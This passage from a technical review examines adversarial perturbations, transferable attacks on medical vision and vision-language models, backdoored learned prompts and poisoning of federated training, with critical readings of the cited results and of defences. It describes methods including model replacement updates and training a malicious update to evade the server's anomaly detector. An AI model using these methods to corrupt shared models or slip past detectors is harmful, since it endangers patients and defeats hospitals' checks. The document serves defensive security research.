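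The pattern lowered accuracy on UNI2-h to 12.3%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% on Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% on Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Virchow2 had been the least sensitive of ten models to differences between laboratories, so working well on another hospital's slides evidently does not make a model hard to attack.

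These three models come from different developers and do not share weights, so shared weights cannot explain the transfer. Wang and colleagues think the models have converged on similar ways of representing tissue. All seven models are also vision transformers, mostly with 14-pixel patches, and the attack pattern often shows a grid that lines up with the patches. If that alignment matters, cropping or resizing the image after the attack might weaken the attack. The perturbation budget was also large, at 20/255, nearly eight times the one that Bortsova and colleagues chose.

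Two of the seven models come from the company Paige and three from Bioptimus, so they are not seven independent tests. The experiment also classified single small tiles, whereas a pathologist's software usually combines thousands of tiles from a slide. Wang and colleagues expect slide-level results to suffer too but did not test them.

Evidence from outside medicine shows that some encoders resist transferred attacks much better than others. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images that used different public encoders. Attacks between Swin and CLIP succeeded about 56% of the time, but attacks from either of these to DINOv2 succeeded only 8% to 10% of the time. Attacks computed on DINOv2 succeeded on 31% of images with CLIP and 28% with Swin.

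### Models that read images and answer in words

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) attacked MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, by perturbing images of confirmed cancers. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time when the perturbations were computed with MedGemma's own weights, and 37% of the time when they were computed on three other public models. The same transfer attacks succeeded in 44% of attempts against GPT-5, 17% against Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% against Claude 4 Sonnet, all general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced.

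The study used only 18 cases, so the gap between MedGemma and GPT-5 amounts to about one patient. That gap is too small to show whether medical training makes a model easier or harder to fool. But the difference between attacking with the weights and without them is large enough to take seriously.

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations for 1,000 medical images on four public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They altered only patches outside the area that matters for the diagnosis, and steered CLIP's attention towards those patches. A language model then graded each wrong answer, giving more credit if the false diagnosis was plausible. Two general models scored 0.79 and 0.75, and two medical models scored 0.68 and 0.39, where a higher score means a more successful attack. These grades are not success rates, so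 they can't be compared with the 37% for MedGemma. The two medical models differed more from each other than the higher-scoring one differed from the general models.

### A backdoor that moves between models

Sites may also share components smaller than an encoder, such as learned prompts. Some medical foundation models classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a text such as "a chest X-ray of pneumonia". In prompt learning, a developer keeps the model's weights fixed and replaces the wording around the class name with a short list of trained numbers, called the prompt. Training a prompt takes few images and produces a file that is easy to share.

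*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that carry a backdoor. The attacker trains the prompt together with a trigger of faint noise and a small patch in the corner of the image. On clean images, the prompt usually works about as well as one without a backdoor. On images with the trigger, it produced the attacker's chosen label 82% to 100% of the time across four models and six datasets of X-ray or tissue images.

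The researchers then moved the prompt and trigger to another model without any adjustment. When they moved them from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, both used for X-rays, the backdoor's success rate was within 10 percentage points of that of a backdoor trained on BioMedCLIP itself. The backdoor was considerably weaker when moved from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. This difference may arise because BioMedCLIP is easier to attack, since an older attack that uses only a fixed patch succeeded on at least 94% of images with BioMedCLIP, compared with 28% to 51% with MedCLIP.

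How well the backdoor transferred between two pathology models, PLIP and QuiltNet, depended on the dataset. It transferred best on images of digestive tumours, but the prompt taken from one model also made the other noticeably less accurate on clean images. A hospital that tested the prompt before use would have reason to reject it, but not necessarily to suspect an attack.

Khan and colleagues also propose a repair in which the hospital trains a new prompt on a few clean images and pushes it away from the suspect prompt. This cut the backdoor's success rate on MedCLIP from 99.6% to 5.1% for one X-ray dataset, but on QuiltNet the success rate was still 52% to 67%. One possible reason is that the trigger noise is itself an adversarial perturbation against the encoder, and the repair does not change the encoder.

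### Which cause matters most in each field

For retinal photographs, shared pretraining affected the transfer of attacks far more than shared architecture or training images did, and it left a model vulnerable even when its training images were private.

The order of importance is less clear for chest X-rays. Shared pretraining mattered slightly more than a shared architecture when the target started from ImageNet weights, and the training images mattered least when it started from random weights. Skin images probably behave like retinal ones, since photographs were much more useful against a pretrained network, but none of these studies tested transfer between separately trained skin models under comparable conditions. For abdominal CT, a shared encoder was enough to ruin the outlines. Xia and colleagues did not compare it with a different encoder, so the importance of sharing an encoder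 relative to other causes is unknown.

In pathology, shared architecture matters most for transfer between conventional networks, and shared training images matter nearly as much. Results from foundation models are consistent with this, because the attack transferred between models with different weights but similar designs. However, those models also had similar training methods, and no experiment has separated the effect of design from that of training method.

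Almost none of this evidence involves truly different hospitals. Bortsova and colleagues split single collections and used the same preprocessing for surrogate and target. The pathology foundation models come closest to an exception, since different groups trained them on different slides. But in the main test, Wang and colleagues computed and tested their pattern on two closely related collections of colorectal tissue, where it lowered accuracy by 72 percentage points for Virchow2 and 48 for Prov-GigaPath. The same pattern lowered accuracy by only about 20% on tumour images from a separate collection, the Cancer Genome Atlas.

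## Attacks by a participant on models trained by federated learning

When hospitals train their models separately, an attacker has to build a surrogate and hope that its perturbations transfer. Under plain federated averaging, every client receives the same final weights, so a malicious client has the target model itself. The cosine $R$ between the gradient of the client's copy and the target's gradient is 1, and the perturbation is just as strong at another hospital.

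The client can also behave honestly during training, returning genuine updates from its own scans, and compute perturbations on its own computer only after the model is finished. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) points out that this leaves the server and the other clients nothing to detect during training. A server can look for poisoning by comparing the clients' updates and discarding unusual ones, but this client's updates are genuine, so the first sign of the attack is an altered image arriving elsewhere.

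Delivering that image is harder in medicine than in spam filtering, the main example Kim and colleagues use, because anyone can send an email. A malicious hospital would have to get a scan into another hospital's archive, perhaps by referring a patient with images attached. An insurer that checks claims with the same model would be an easier target, because hospitals already send it images. Darzi and colleagues also consider an outsider who breaks into one of the clients. That may be the more realistic danger, because in a network of 20 hospitals, the outsider can steal the weights from whichever is least protected.

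### What an insider gains

Kim and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the pictures unevenly among 40 clients and compared federated averaging with local training, in which each client uses only its own pictures. They also tested a personalised method called FedEM, which treats each client's data as a mixture of a few underlying kinds, in this case three. The clients jointly train one model for each kind, and client $c$ combines them in its own proportions:

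$$h_c = \sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_{c,m}\,h_m$$

Here $h_m$ is the shared model for kind $m$, and $\pi_{c,m}$ is the weight that client $c$ gives it. A malicious client has the shared models but not the weights that other clients give them, so its attack is grey-box.

Every client attacked every other client with ten-step PGD, using perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 4.5. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that limit would be equivalent to changing every value by 0.08, or about 21 of 255 steps, which is a large change. For comparison, an outside attacker trained a separate federated model from a different random start and used it as a surrogate. The table gives the share of images that the victim classified correctly.

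| Training method | No attack | Attack by another client | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Local training | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Personalised (FedEM) | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

When the model was trained with federated averaging, the insider's attack worked every time, and the outsider's was almost as effective. This outsider was unusually well equipped, because its surrogate had the same architecture and the same kind of training as the target. The insider's advantage was clearer on two other datasets. On photographs of celebrities, the accuracy of the model trained with federated averaging fell from 0.78 to 0.13 under the outsider's attack and to 0.00 under the insider's. On a text dataset of real and fake news, it fell from 0.61 to 0.25 and 0.00, respectively.

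Local training looks safe in the table mainly because the local models were so poor that they misclassified 62% of the images without any attack. On these numbers, a client would get more correct answers from the shared model unless someone attacked more than about 62% of its images. (The two percentages are equal by coincidence.) Such averages can understate the harm, since an attacker can choose the few images where an error matters most.

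Personalisation kept much more of the accuracy, but it protects each client with only three secret weights. Because the weights add up to 1, an attacker who already has the three shared models has only two unknown numbers to find and could try many combinations. Kim and colleagues did something similar by letting up to three malicious clients average their perturbations, and attacks on the personalised models then succeeded more often.

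### Brain tumours and lymph nodes

The medical evidence comes mostly from one research group. Darzi and colleagues had three clients jointly train a small convolutional network on three tasks. Two tasks used brain MRIs, one for meningiomas and one for gliomas, and the third used microscope images of lymph nodes to identify cancer. Each client held a different part of the data and took a turn as the attacker. The attacks used 100 test images per task. An attack succeeded if it changed the predicted label, and the researchers averaged the success rate over all clients.

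A follow-up, *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), describes an attack that uses the new global model each client receives every round. The malicious client trains honestly but keeps a pattern of noise. In each of the last ten rounds, it adjusts the pattern to push the new model's output on a noisy image further from its output on the clean image. After training, it uses the saved noise as the starting point for an ordinary attack. The table gives percentages from both papers.

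| Task | Accuracy before attack | Success with 20 steps | Success with 40 steps | Success with one step from saved noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 84.1 | 27.5 | 33.0 | 63.9 |
| Glioma | 61.8 | 51.8 | 63.8 | 70.6 |
| Lymph node | 77.0 | 61.0 | 82.3 | 90.9 |

The 40-step attack succeeded 33% to 82% of the time, compared with 100% on CIFAR-10. One reason is that the server added random noise to the copy of the model it sent each client, so the copies differed slightly. The noise was part of differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one patient. Attacks worked less well on the other clients' copies than on the attacker's own, though Darzi and colleagues consider this protection unreliable.

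The attack was also weaker than 40 steps might suggest. According to the follow-up, the perturbation budget was 0.05 and each step changed a pixel by 0.001, so a pixel could move at most 0.02 from its random starting value in 20 steps and 0.04 in 40. The attack therefore had too few steps to use the whole budget, which probably explains why doubling the steps helped so much.

This also makes the saved noise look better than it is. The noise can already use the full budget before the final step, while the ordinary attack starts from random values and moves them only part of the way. Larger steps might have removed much of the difference. The one-step attack took about 0.2 seconds for a batch of MRIs, compared with 6.8 seconds for 40 steps, but the 0.2 seconds seems to exclude the client's work during training.

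An attack's success rate also depends on how success is defined. In the lymph-node task, the attack changed 82% of the labels, although only 77% of the images had the right label before the attack. If the attacked images were typical, at least 5% of them must have changed from wrong to right.

A second measure in the follow-up avoids this problem and is closer to what a real attacker would do. The attacker first tries each altered image on its own copy of the model and keeps only those that work, and the measure counts only images that the victim had classified correctly. By this measure, the 40-step attack fooled the other clients 75% to 84% of the time without the saved noise and 82% to 87% with it. The noise may help because successive global models act like slightly different surrogates, so a perturbation that works on all of them depends less on the quirks of any one. But the paper's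 conclusion that the saved noise "simply increases transferability" is too strong, because the benefit was negligible for meningioma, and for lymph nodes the one-step attack's success fell from 91% to 86% with the noise.

### When a client cannot open the model

All of these attacks require a client to be able to read the weights it receives. Li and colleagues assume that it cannot, because the provider can put the model inside encrypted software. Google, for example, trains its phone keyboard on what people type without showing them the model. The attacker in Li and colleagues' study takes part in the training honestly, then trains a surrogate model on the data of the clients it controls.

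They began with surrogates trained on all of the training data. The experiments used ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10 images divided evenly among 100 clients. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training each model when it reached 90% accuracy. The table gives the transfer rate, which is the share of altered images that fooled the target among those that fooled the surrogate. It includes only images that both models classified correctly before they were altered.

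| Surrogate's training | Federated target | Centrally trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 71.9% | 91.5% |
| Federated | 99.8% | 97.7% |

An outsider with a centrally trained surrogate would therefore do less well against a federated model than against a central one. On ImageNet200, a larger collection of photographs, the rates were 54% against the federated model and 83% against the central one. But this advantage disappears if the attacker trains the surrogate by federated learning, which it can do alone by dividing its data among simulated clients. Using the same division as the real system made no significant difference. Federated training also gave little protection against an attacker with the model's weights, since the undefended ResNet-50 then classified only 0.05% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

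Li and colleagues next gave the attacker the data of only a few clients, but the paper is inconsistent about how much data the attacker needed. The abstract reports a transfer rate above 80% with 3% of the clients' data. The introduction gives 70% with 5% of the data and 80% with 7%, rising to 81% and 85% with AutoAttack, a combination of standard attacks. The results section reports that AutoAttack passed 80% with the data of three of the 100 clients and peaked at 85% with the data of ten. Together, these figures suggest that 3% to 7% of the data was enough for a transfer rate of about 80%, depending on the attack.

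The attacker also had to train the surrogate well. With data from one or two clients, ordinary training gave a transfer rate of around 3%. Starting from ImageNet weights and varying the training images raised it to 36% and 48%. Images of the same kind from outside the federated training produced a worse surrogate, so taking part gave the attacker an advantage.

A hospital network is more likely to have ten members than 100. In a ten-client version of the experiment, the transfer rate was above 60% with one malicious client and reached 90% with two.

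Sealing the model would therefore make an attack harder without preventing it, and would also make it difficult for honest hospitals to test or fine-tune the model. A client that can run the sealed model freely can also use the outputs to guide an attack, as in the query experiments on preprocessing.

### How differences in the clients' data enter the mathematics

Clients' models differ briefly in each round, after each client trains on its own data and before the server averages the results. Under a personalised method, some of that difference remains in the finished models. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on how much the difference can weaken an attack. They used FedProx, a version of federated averaging that penalises a client for moving its weights far from the global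 model.

They measured transfer by comparing the attacker's loss $\ell_A$ with the victim's loss $\ell_V$ on the same altered image $x'$. If the two losses are close, an image that badly misleads the attacker's model will also mislead the victim's. Assuming that the loss changes by at most $\iota$ for each unit of distance between two sets of weights, the gap between the losses is at most $\iota\lVert w_A-w_V\rVert$, where $w_A$ and $w_V$ are the two clients' weights.

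Both clients start a round from the same global model, so at first the distance is zero. Each training step can then multiply the existing distance by at most $b$ and add some new distance, because the two clients have different shares of each class. After $m$ steps, the limit is

$$\left|\ell_A(x')-\ell_V(x')\right| \le \iota\,\eta\,D\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\,G_l \qquad\text{with}\qquad D=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|p_V(c)-p_A(c)\right|$$

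Here $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in the attacker's and victim's data, and $D$ is their total difference over all $C$ classes. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step, and $G_l$ is the largest gradient $l$ steps before the last one. The factor $b$ equals $1-\eta\mu+\eta\gamma$, where $\mu$ is the strength of the FedProx penalty and $\gamma$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. A stronger penalty makes $b$ smaller and keeps the models closer together.

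The theorem as printed adds the class difference to the final sum, but the proof multiplies them, as here, when it bounds the distance between the two clients' weights. The printed theorem also omits the absolute values of the separate class differences. Without them, $D$ would always be zero, because each client's shares add up to 1.

Suppose half of the attacker's scans show disease, compared with 40% of the victim's. Then $D$ is 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2. With invented values of 1 for $\iota$, $b$ and every $G_l$, a learning rate of 0.01 and 50 steps, the two models' losses can differ by at most 0.01 × 0.2 × 50, or 0.1. If an altered scan gives the attacker's model a loss of 3, the loss of the victim's model is at least 2.9, so it gives the correct answer a probability of at most about 5.5%. If only 10% of the victim's scans showed disease, $D$ would be 0.8, the losses could differ by up to 0.4,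 and that probability would still be at most about 7.4%.

The formula can show that an attack must transfer, but not that it will fail, because the losses can be similar even when $D$ is large. The proof also assumes that images of each class have the same typical effect on training at both sites, as if pneumonia looked the same on both hospitals' X-rays. Different scanners break that assumption, so two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses could have a $D$ of zero and still end up with different models.

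Xiong and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, with 10 or 100 clients. The gap between the losses tended to grow with the class difference, with rank correlations above 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.5 on the house numbers. But this relationship was far too weak to protect the models. Every undefended model classified less than 1% of the attacked images correctly, even when the clients' data were dissimilar.

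Li and colleagues found a similar tendency for outside attacks, which transferred less well when the federated system had more clients or averaged more of them in each round. Uneven data also reduced transfer to ResNet-50, but two of the study's measures of unevenness had no significant effect with a simpler network.

### A public encoder in a federated model

Hospitals can also start from a public encoder and jointly train only a small classifier on top of it. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) froze the image encoder of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with captions, and used five clients to train classifiers for bowel tissue, organs on CT and kidney cells.

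The study compared federated averaging and FedProx with two methods that keep part of the model private. In FedPer each client has its own classifier, and in FedBN each has its own normalisation layers. The attacks were white-box and took place at inference time. The results show how easily someone who holds a particular model can fool it, but not whether a perturbation that fools one client's personalised model also fools another's.

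In a smaller experiment, the researchers retrained the whole encoder instead of freezing it. The table gives accuracy percentages for CT images of organs, the only ones they used in both experiments. The attack is ten-step PGD with the smallest budget, 0.01.

| Method | Frozen encoder, no attack | Frozen encoder, attacked | Retrained encoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 90.1 | 77.0 | 5.2 |
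| FedProx | 76.1 | 5.6 | 89.4 |
| FedPer | 40.8 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| FedBN | 72.9 | 2.8 | 96.4 |

Federated averaging was by far the most robust method when the encoder was frozen, but by far the worst when it was retrained. The attack can't have caused the poor result, because the reported success rate was only 8.8%. Guessing among 11 organs would be right about 9% of the time, so the retrained model had probably failed during training. The paper doesn't report the retrained models' accuracy before the attack, which would show whether it had.

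The other three retrained models still classified 75% to 89% of the images correctly under PGD at the largest budget, 0.05, which is suspiciously high. The same kind of attack, with a budget of 0.02, had reduced the accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' undefended classifiers to zero. The step size again explains part of the difference, since ten steps of 0.003 can use only 0.03 of the budget. However, the one-step attack used all of it, and FedBN still scored 88.9%. It seems more likely that the attack worked poorly on these models than that full retraining made them robust. A hospital network should not choose a training method based on either ranking.

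The evasion experiments altered test images after training had finished, so those images never contributed to an update that the server could average. The experiments therefore did not test the abstract's claim that perturbations made by one client "propagate through federated aggregation". Only a separate backdoor experiment altered the training.

### Adversarial training and personalisation as defences

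The usual defence against evasion is adversarial training, and clients in a federated system can each do it on their own data. Kim and colleagues had every client perturb half of its training images. They also combined adversarial training with FedEM in a method they call pFedDef. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Adversarial training added to | No attack | Attack by another client | Attack by an outsider |
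|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Local training | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Personalised training (pFedDef) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

With federated averaging, adversarial training made the outsider's attack almost harmless. The insider still did a great deal of damage because it computed its perturbations on the adversarially trained model itself. A test that used only outside attackers would make the system look much safer than it is. The result may also understate the risk from outsiders, since one who trained its surrogate model adversarially would probably do better.

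Personalisation raised accuracy under the insider's attack from 0.30 to 0.48, which is the relative improvement of 60% reported in the abstract. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.14 and accuracy under the outsider's attack by 0.15. If accuracy is averaged over attacked and unattacked images, the ordinary federated model beats the adversarially trained one unless an insider attacks more than 30% of the images, and pFedDef becomes the better of the two defences only above 44%. Few hospitals would accept this loss of accuracy to defend against an attack that nobody has yet documented in a clinic.

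However, the loss of ordinary accuracy depends on the data. On the celebrity photographs, pFedDef matched the ordinary accuracy of plain federated averaging, 0.78, and raised accuracy under the insider's attack from 0.00 to 0.35. Those photographs were also divided more naturally between clients.

The two defences seem to reinforce each other. Kim and colleagues moved images in the direction of an attack and measured the distance between the points where two clients' models changed their answers. The average distance was 4.5 for FedEM and 32.7 for pFedDef. In the direction of an ordinary image from another class, it rose only from 6.8 for FedEM to 8.8 for pFedDef. Some of the increase may occur because adversarial training means an image must be moved further before any model's answer changes. But pFedDef also withstood the colluding clients that had weakened FedEM.

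Its main practical drawback is the computation needed to generate perturbed images throughout training, a problem that the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also mentions. To spread the work, pFedDef lets clients with spare computing power perturb more of their images on behalf of clients with similar data. Perturbing more than about 30% of the images, or using more than five attack steps, brought little further benefit.

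A hospital could get part of the protection with less computation by training the finished global model a little further on its own scans. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this local tuning steadily increased robustness to attacks by insiders. When the shared model had already gone through adversarial training, tuning raised its robustness to about the level of pFedDef. Too much tuning made the models overfit, which lowered their ordinary accuracy. A hospital could check for overfitting on held-out scans, but nobody else would have tested its tuned model.

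Adversarial training may work less well when hospitals' data differ. Under attack on CIFAR-10, one of Xiong and colleagues' networks was 82% accurate when the clients had similar data but only 48% accurate when they did not. For insider attacks, however, Kim and colleagues found that dissimilar data made the adversarially trained shared model more robust. The attacks may not be comparable. An adversarially trained federated network in Li and colleagues' study scored only 39% on CIFAR-10 with the same attack budget when the attacker had its weights. That is far below Xiong and colleagues' 82%, so their attacker probably knew much less about the network.

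### Noise and filters

Random noise can also make the clients' copies differ. In *Fed-Safe*, Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen (2023) adversarially trained the finished global model at the server and then added different noise to each client's copy. They used the same brain and lymph-node images as before.

With adversarial training and noise added to the clients' copies of the model, an attacker using the largest perturbation setting could change 41% of the MRI labels on its own copy but only 15% on average across the clients. With adversarial training alone, the figures were 46% and 27%. The noise did not help for lymph nodes, where the figures were 65% and 34% with it and 54% and 32% without it. Several malicious clients could also average their copies to cancel some of the noise.

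For glioma, both defences reduced the average attack success rate to zero at every setting. This may overstate the protection, because the measure counts only changed labels. A model that gave every patient the same answer would also score zero, and the undefended glioma model was right only 62% of the time. Darzi and colleagues acknowledge that the noise can reduce ordinary accuracy and leave that trade-off for further study.

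Other defences try to clean each incoming image. Xiong and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split an image into a sum of simple patterns, and let the model learn how much of each pattern to keep. Combined with adversarial training, this raised accuracy under attack by 1 to 9 percentage points over adversarial training alone. They tested it only on everyday photographs, and a filter that suppresses faint patterns would need careful checking before it was used to look for small nodules.

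Fime and colleagues tried two defences that need no retraining. Test-time counterattack adds a second perturbation to the image to push its embedding away from where the attacker put it. CLIPure adjusts the embedding until it resembles that of a clean image. They conclude that both help, but their results are mixed. On CT organs under the weakest PGD attack, the federated-averaging model scored 77.0% with no defence, 73.8% with CLIPure and 21.0% with the counterattack. On kidney cells, the same model with the counterattack scored 32.07% under every attack at every budget, which suggests that it was predicting the same class for every image.

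CLIPure did help some models that had failed completely. For FedPer on bowel tissue, it raised accuracy under the strongest PGD attack from zero to 48.5%. Each prediction took about 1.8 times as long with CLIPure, compared with 1.2 times with the counterattack.

*MedFedPure* (2025) combines several of these ideas for brain MRI. Each hospital has a personalised classifier, a detector that looks for altered scans and an image generator that tries to remove the perturbation. Accuracy under attack rose from 49.5% to 87.3%, and accuracy on clean scans was 97.7%. These are the best results of any medical defence discussed here, and the whole system runs inside the hospital. But an insider may have nearly the same detector and generator as its victim and could design a perturbation to evade them. Detectors of image-scaling attacks did far worse once the attacker knew how they worked, so a defence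 of this kind for a federated network needs testing against a client that has a copy of it.

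## Poisoning the shared model during federated training

When a client corrupts federated training, the server can build that client's backdoor into the model that every hospital receives. The attacker then may not need to get an altered image into another hospital's archive, as it would if it had trained honestly and attacked afterwards.

### How one client can outweigh the rest

With five clients of equal size, each client's weights count for a fifth of the average. Suppose one weight in the global model is 0.40 and training has nearly finished, so the four honest clients all return about 0.40. In the attacker's backdoored model, this weight is 0.60. If the attacker returns 0.60, the average rises to 0.44, and later rounds of honest training will probably undo that change. To make the average 0.60, the attacker has to return 1.40.

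Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced this method, which they call model replacement. Let $G$ be the current global weights, $X$ the backdoored weights and $\Delta_i$ the change that honest client $i$ makes. The attacker multiplies its own change, $X-G$, by five to cancel the division by five:

$$G_{\text{new}} = G+\frac{1}{5}\left(5(X-G)+\sum_{i=2}^{5}\Delta_i\right) = X+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=2}^{5}\Delta_i$$

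Late in training the honest changes mostly cancel, so the new global model is close to $X$.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The backdoor made the model label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. After one client sent a single enlarged update, the global model made this mistake almost every time, and its accuracy on other pictures did not fall. An update trained on the same mislabelled cars but not enlarged failed to plant the backdoor in one round. The success rate was measured on rotated and cropped copies of only three test pictures, and it gradually declined in later rounds. But a hospital usually takes part in every round, so it could send the enlarged update in the last one, before the backdoor has time to fade.

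An unaltered photograph of a green car triggers the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a trigger made of added pixels is less useful to an attacker, who must both corrupt the training and alter the image, whereas an adversarial perturbation only requires altering the image. In a hospital, a natural trigger might be a particular implant or make of scanner, though none of the medical experiments below tested one.

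The simplest protection is a limit on the size of each update. As *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) notes, enlarged updates are generally large overall, so the server can shrink any update $\Delta$ whose length exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\Delta \;\rightarrow\; \Delta\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}\right)$$

In the one-weight example, a limit of 0.10 would cut the attacker's change from 1.00 to 0.10, and the average would move by only 0.02. The attacker could still push the weight in the same direction for many rounds while staying within the limit.

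Enlarging a malicious update doesn't always help the attack much. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), scaling by 5 or 10 raised the attack's success only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy. The paper describes this as scaling the model's weights. If this means the full weights rather than only the change to them, it would also have distorted what the model had already learned.

A dishonest client might not need to enlarge its update if the server weights each client by the amount of data it reports. If five hospitals have 1,000 images each and one reports 4,000, its share of the average rises from 20% to 50%. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found in *Back to the Drawing Board* that capping the amount of data each client contributes was a very effective defence against poisoned data in tests on systems with thousands of clients.

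### Rehearsing the attack

Federated averaging combines models weight by weight, so all the clients need the same architecture. They often start from the same public weights too. An attacker who knows both can simulate the federation before training begins, by dividing some scans among imaginary clients and testing triggers and false labels. The simulation will be less accurate if the other hospitals' scans are very different from these.

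Once the real training starts, the attacker can use each round's global model to check offline whether a planned update would plant the backdoor without lowering accuracy on ordinary scans. Bagdasaryan and colleagues went further and trained the malicious model to look normal as well, by minimising

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{ano}}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the error on a mixture of ordinary and backdoored images, and $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. This assumes the attacker knows which detector the server uses, which is plausible if the hospitals all run the same open-source software.

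### A high success rate in a ruined model

Fime and colleagues also tested a backdoor attack at three strengths in their study of federated CLIP classifiers. The table gives percentages, with a range where results varied by attack strength. Success is the share of images with the trigger to which the model assigned the attacker's label.

| Images | Method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after poisoning | Attack success |
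|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | Federated averaging | 84.7 | 18.7 | 99.9 |
| Bowel tissue | FedProx | 75.5 | 76.0–76.3 | 50.7–56.0 |
| Bowel tissue | FedPer | 75.8 | 82.2–83.0 | 9.4–11.4 |
| Kidney cells | Federated averaging | 59.0 | 32.1 | 100 |
| Kidney cells | FedProx | 46.0 | 43.5–45.0 | 99.8–100 |
| Kidney cells | FedPer | 46.0 | 32.1 | 100 |

With federated averaging on bowel tissue, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85% to 19%. Any hospital that tried the model on its own slides would notice the drop. The results were identical at all three strengths, which suggests that the model gave nearly every image the same label. If that was the attacker's label, the success rate would be close to 100% even without a trigger, and there would be no backdoor.

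The FedProx result on bowel tissue is more worrying because the trigger worked on roughly half the images while accuracy stayed at about 76%, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the attack. On kidney cells, the trigger worked almost every time and accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points, but a model with 46% accuracy would not be used in a clinic.

FedPer's results are hard to explain. The encoder was frozen and each client kept its own classifier, so the clients shared nothing they had trained, and a malicious client should not have been able to affect the others. The attack success rate of 9% to 11% on bowel tissue fits this, since chance alone would produce the attacker's label about 11% of the time among nine classes. The 100% rate on kidney cells doesn't fit, but the model there was probably predicting one class for every image, because its accuracy of 32.07% is exactly the score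 that had suggested this earlier.

The paper doesn't describe the trigger or report how many of the five clients were malicious. It also doesn't report how often the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to images without the trigger. That rate would show which of these backdoors were real.

### One or two malicious hospitals out of four

*Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing*, a master's thesis by Coduri (2025), reports a clearer experiment. Four clients trained a brain MRI classifier with federated averaging for 20 rounds. Malicious clients added a white four-by-four-pixel square to 30%, 60% or 90% of their training scans and labelled those scans "no tumour". They did not enlarge their updates. The table gives the percentage of tumour scans with the square that the final model classified as tumour-free, across the three poisoning rates.

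| Network | Malicious clients | Data divided evenly | Data divided unevenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1 | 29–44 | 18–19 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 99–100 | 99–100 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1 | 41–69 | 45–53 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2 | 93–97 | 88–90 |

The averaging weakened the attack. When Coduri trained the same networks at a single site, poisoning 10% of the images produced a success rate of about 99%. In federated training, one malicious client out of four poisoned between 7.5% and 22.5% of all the images, but the attack succeeded much less often.

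But the attack was also hard to detect. With one malicious client, MobileNetV2 lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary scans, yet it missed up to 69% of tumours when the scan contained a square. The difference between one malicious client and two also matters, because a single client that doubled its update would shift the average about as much as two clients. Coduri didn't test this, and ran each combination of settings only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

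Freezing the pretrained network and training only the classifier made the trigger harder to learn. With one malicious client and evenly divided data, the attack succeeded 8% to 18% of the time on VGG-16 and 20% to 32% on MobileNetV2. In other configurations, when the attack succeeded more often, accuracy on images without the trigger fell, which would alert the hospitals. However, freezing lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy from 98% to 74% before any attack, a loss few hospitals would accept.

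### Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most researchers who study poisoning assume far too many malicious clients, often up to 25%. For Google's phone keyboard, that would mean 250 million compromised phones. They consider 0.1% of clients a practical upper limit for attacks that poison data. For federations of up to 100 organisations, they conclude that poisoned data is completely ineffective even against plain averaging. They also think malicious updates are unlikely in these federations, because professionals maintain the software and contracts bind the members.

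Their experiments concern attacks that try to lower overall accuracy. Coduri's results are compatible with that conclusion, since one malicious client hardly changed MobileNetV2's accuracy, but they show that a backdoor can still succeed. The argument about percentages also doesn't apply to small federations. If four hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 25% of the participants. The point about professional maintenance is a judgement, and it looks optimistic given the unencrypted scans and open image servers described earlier.

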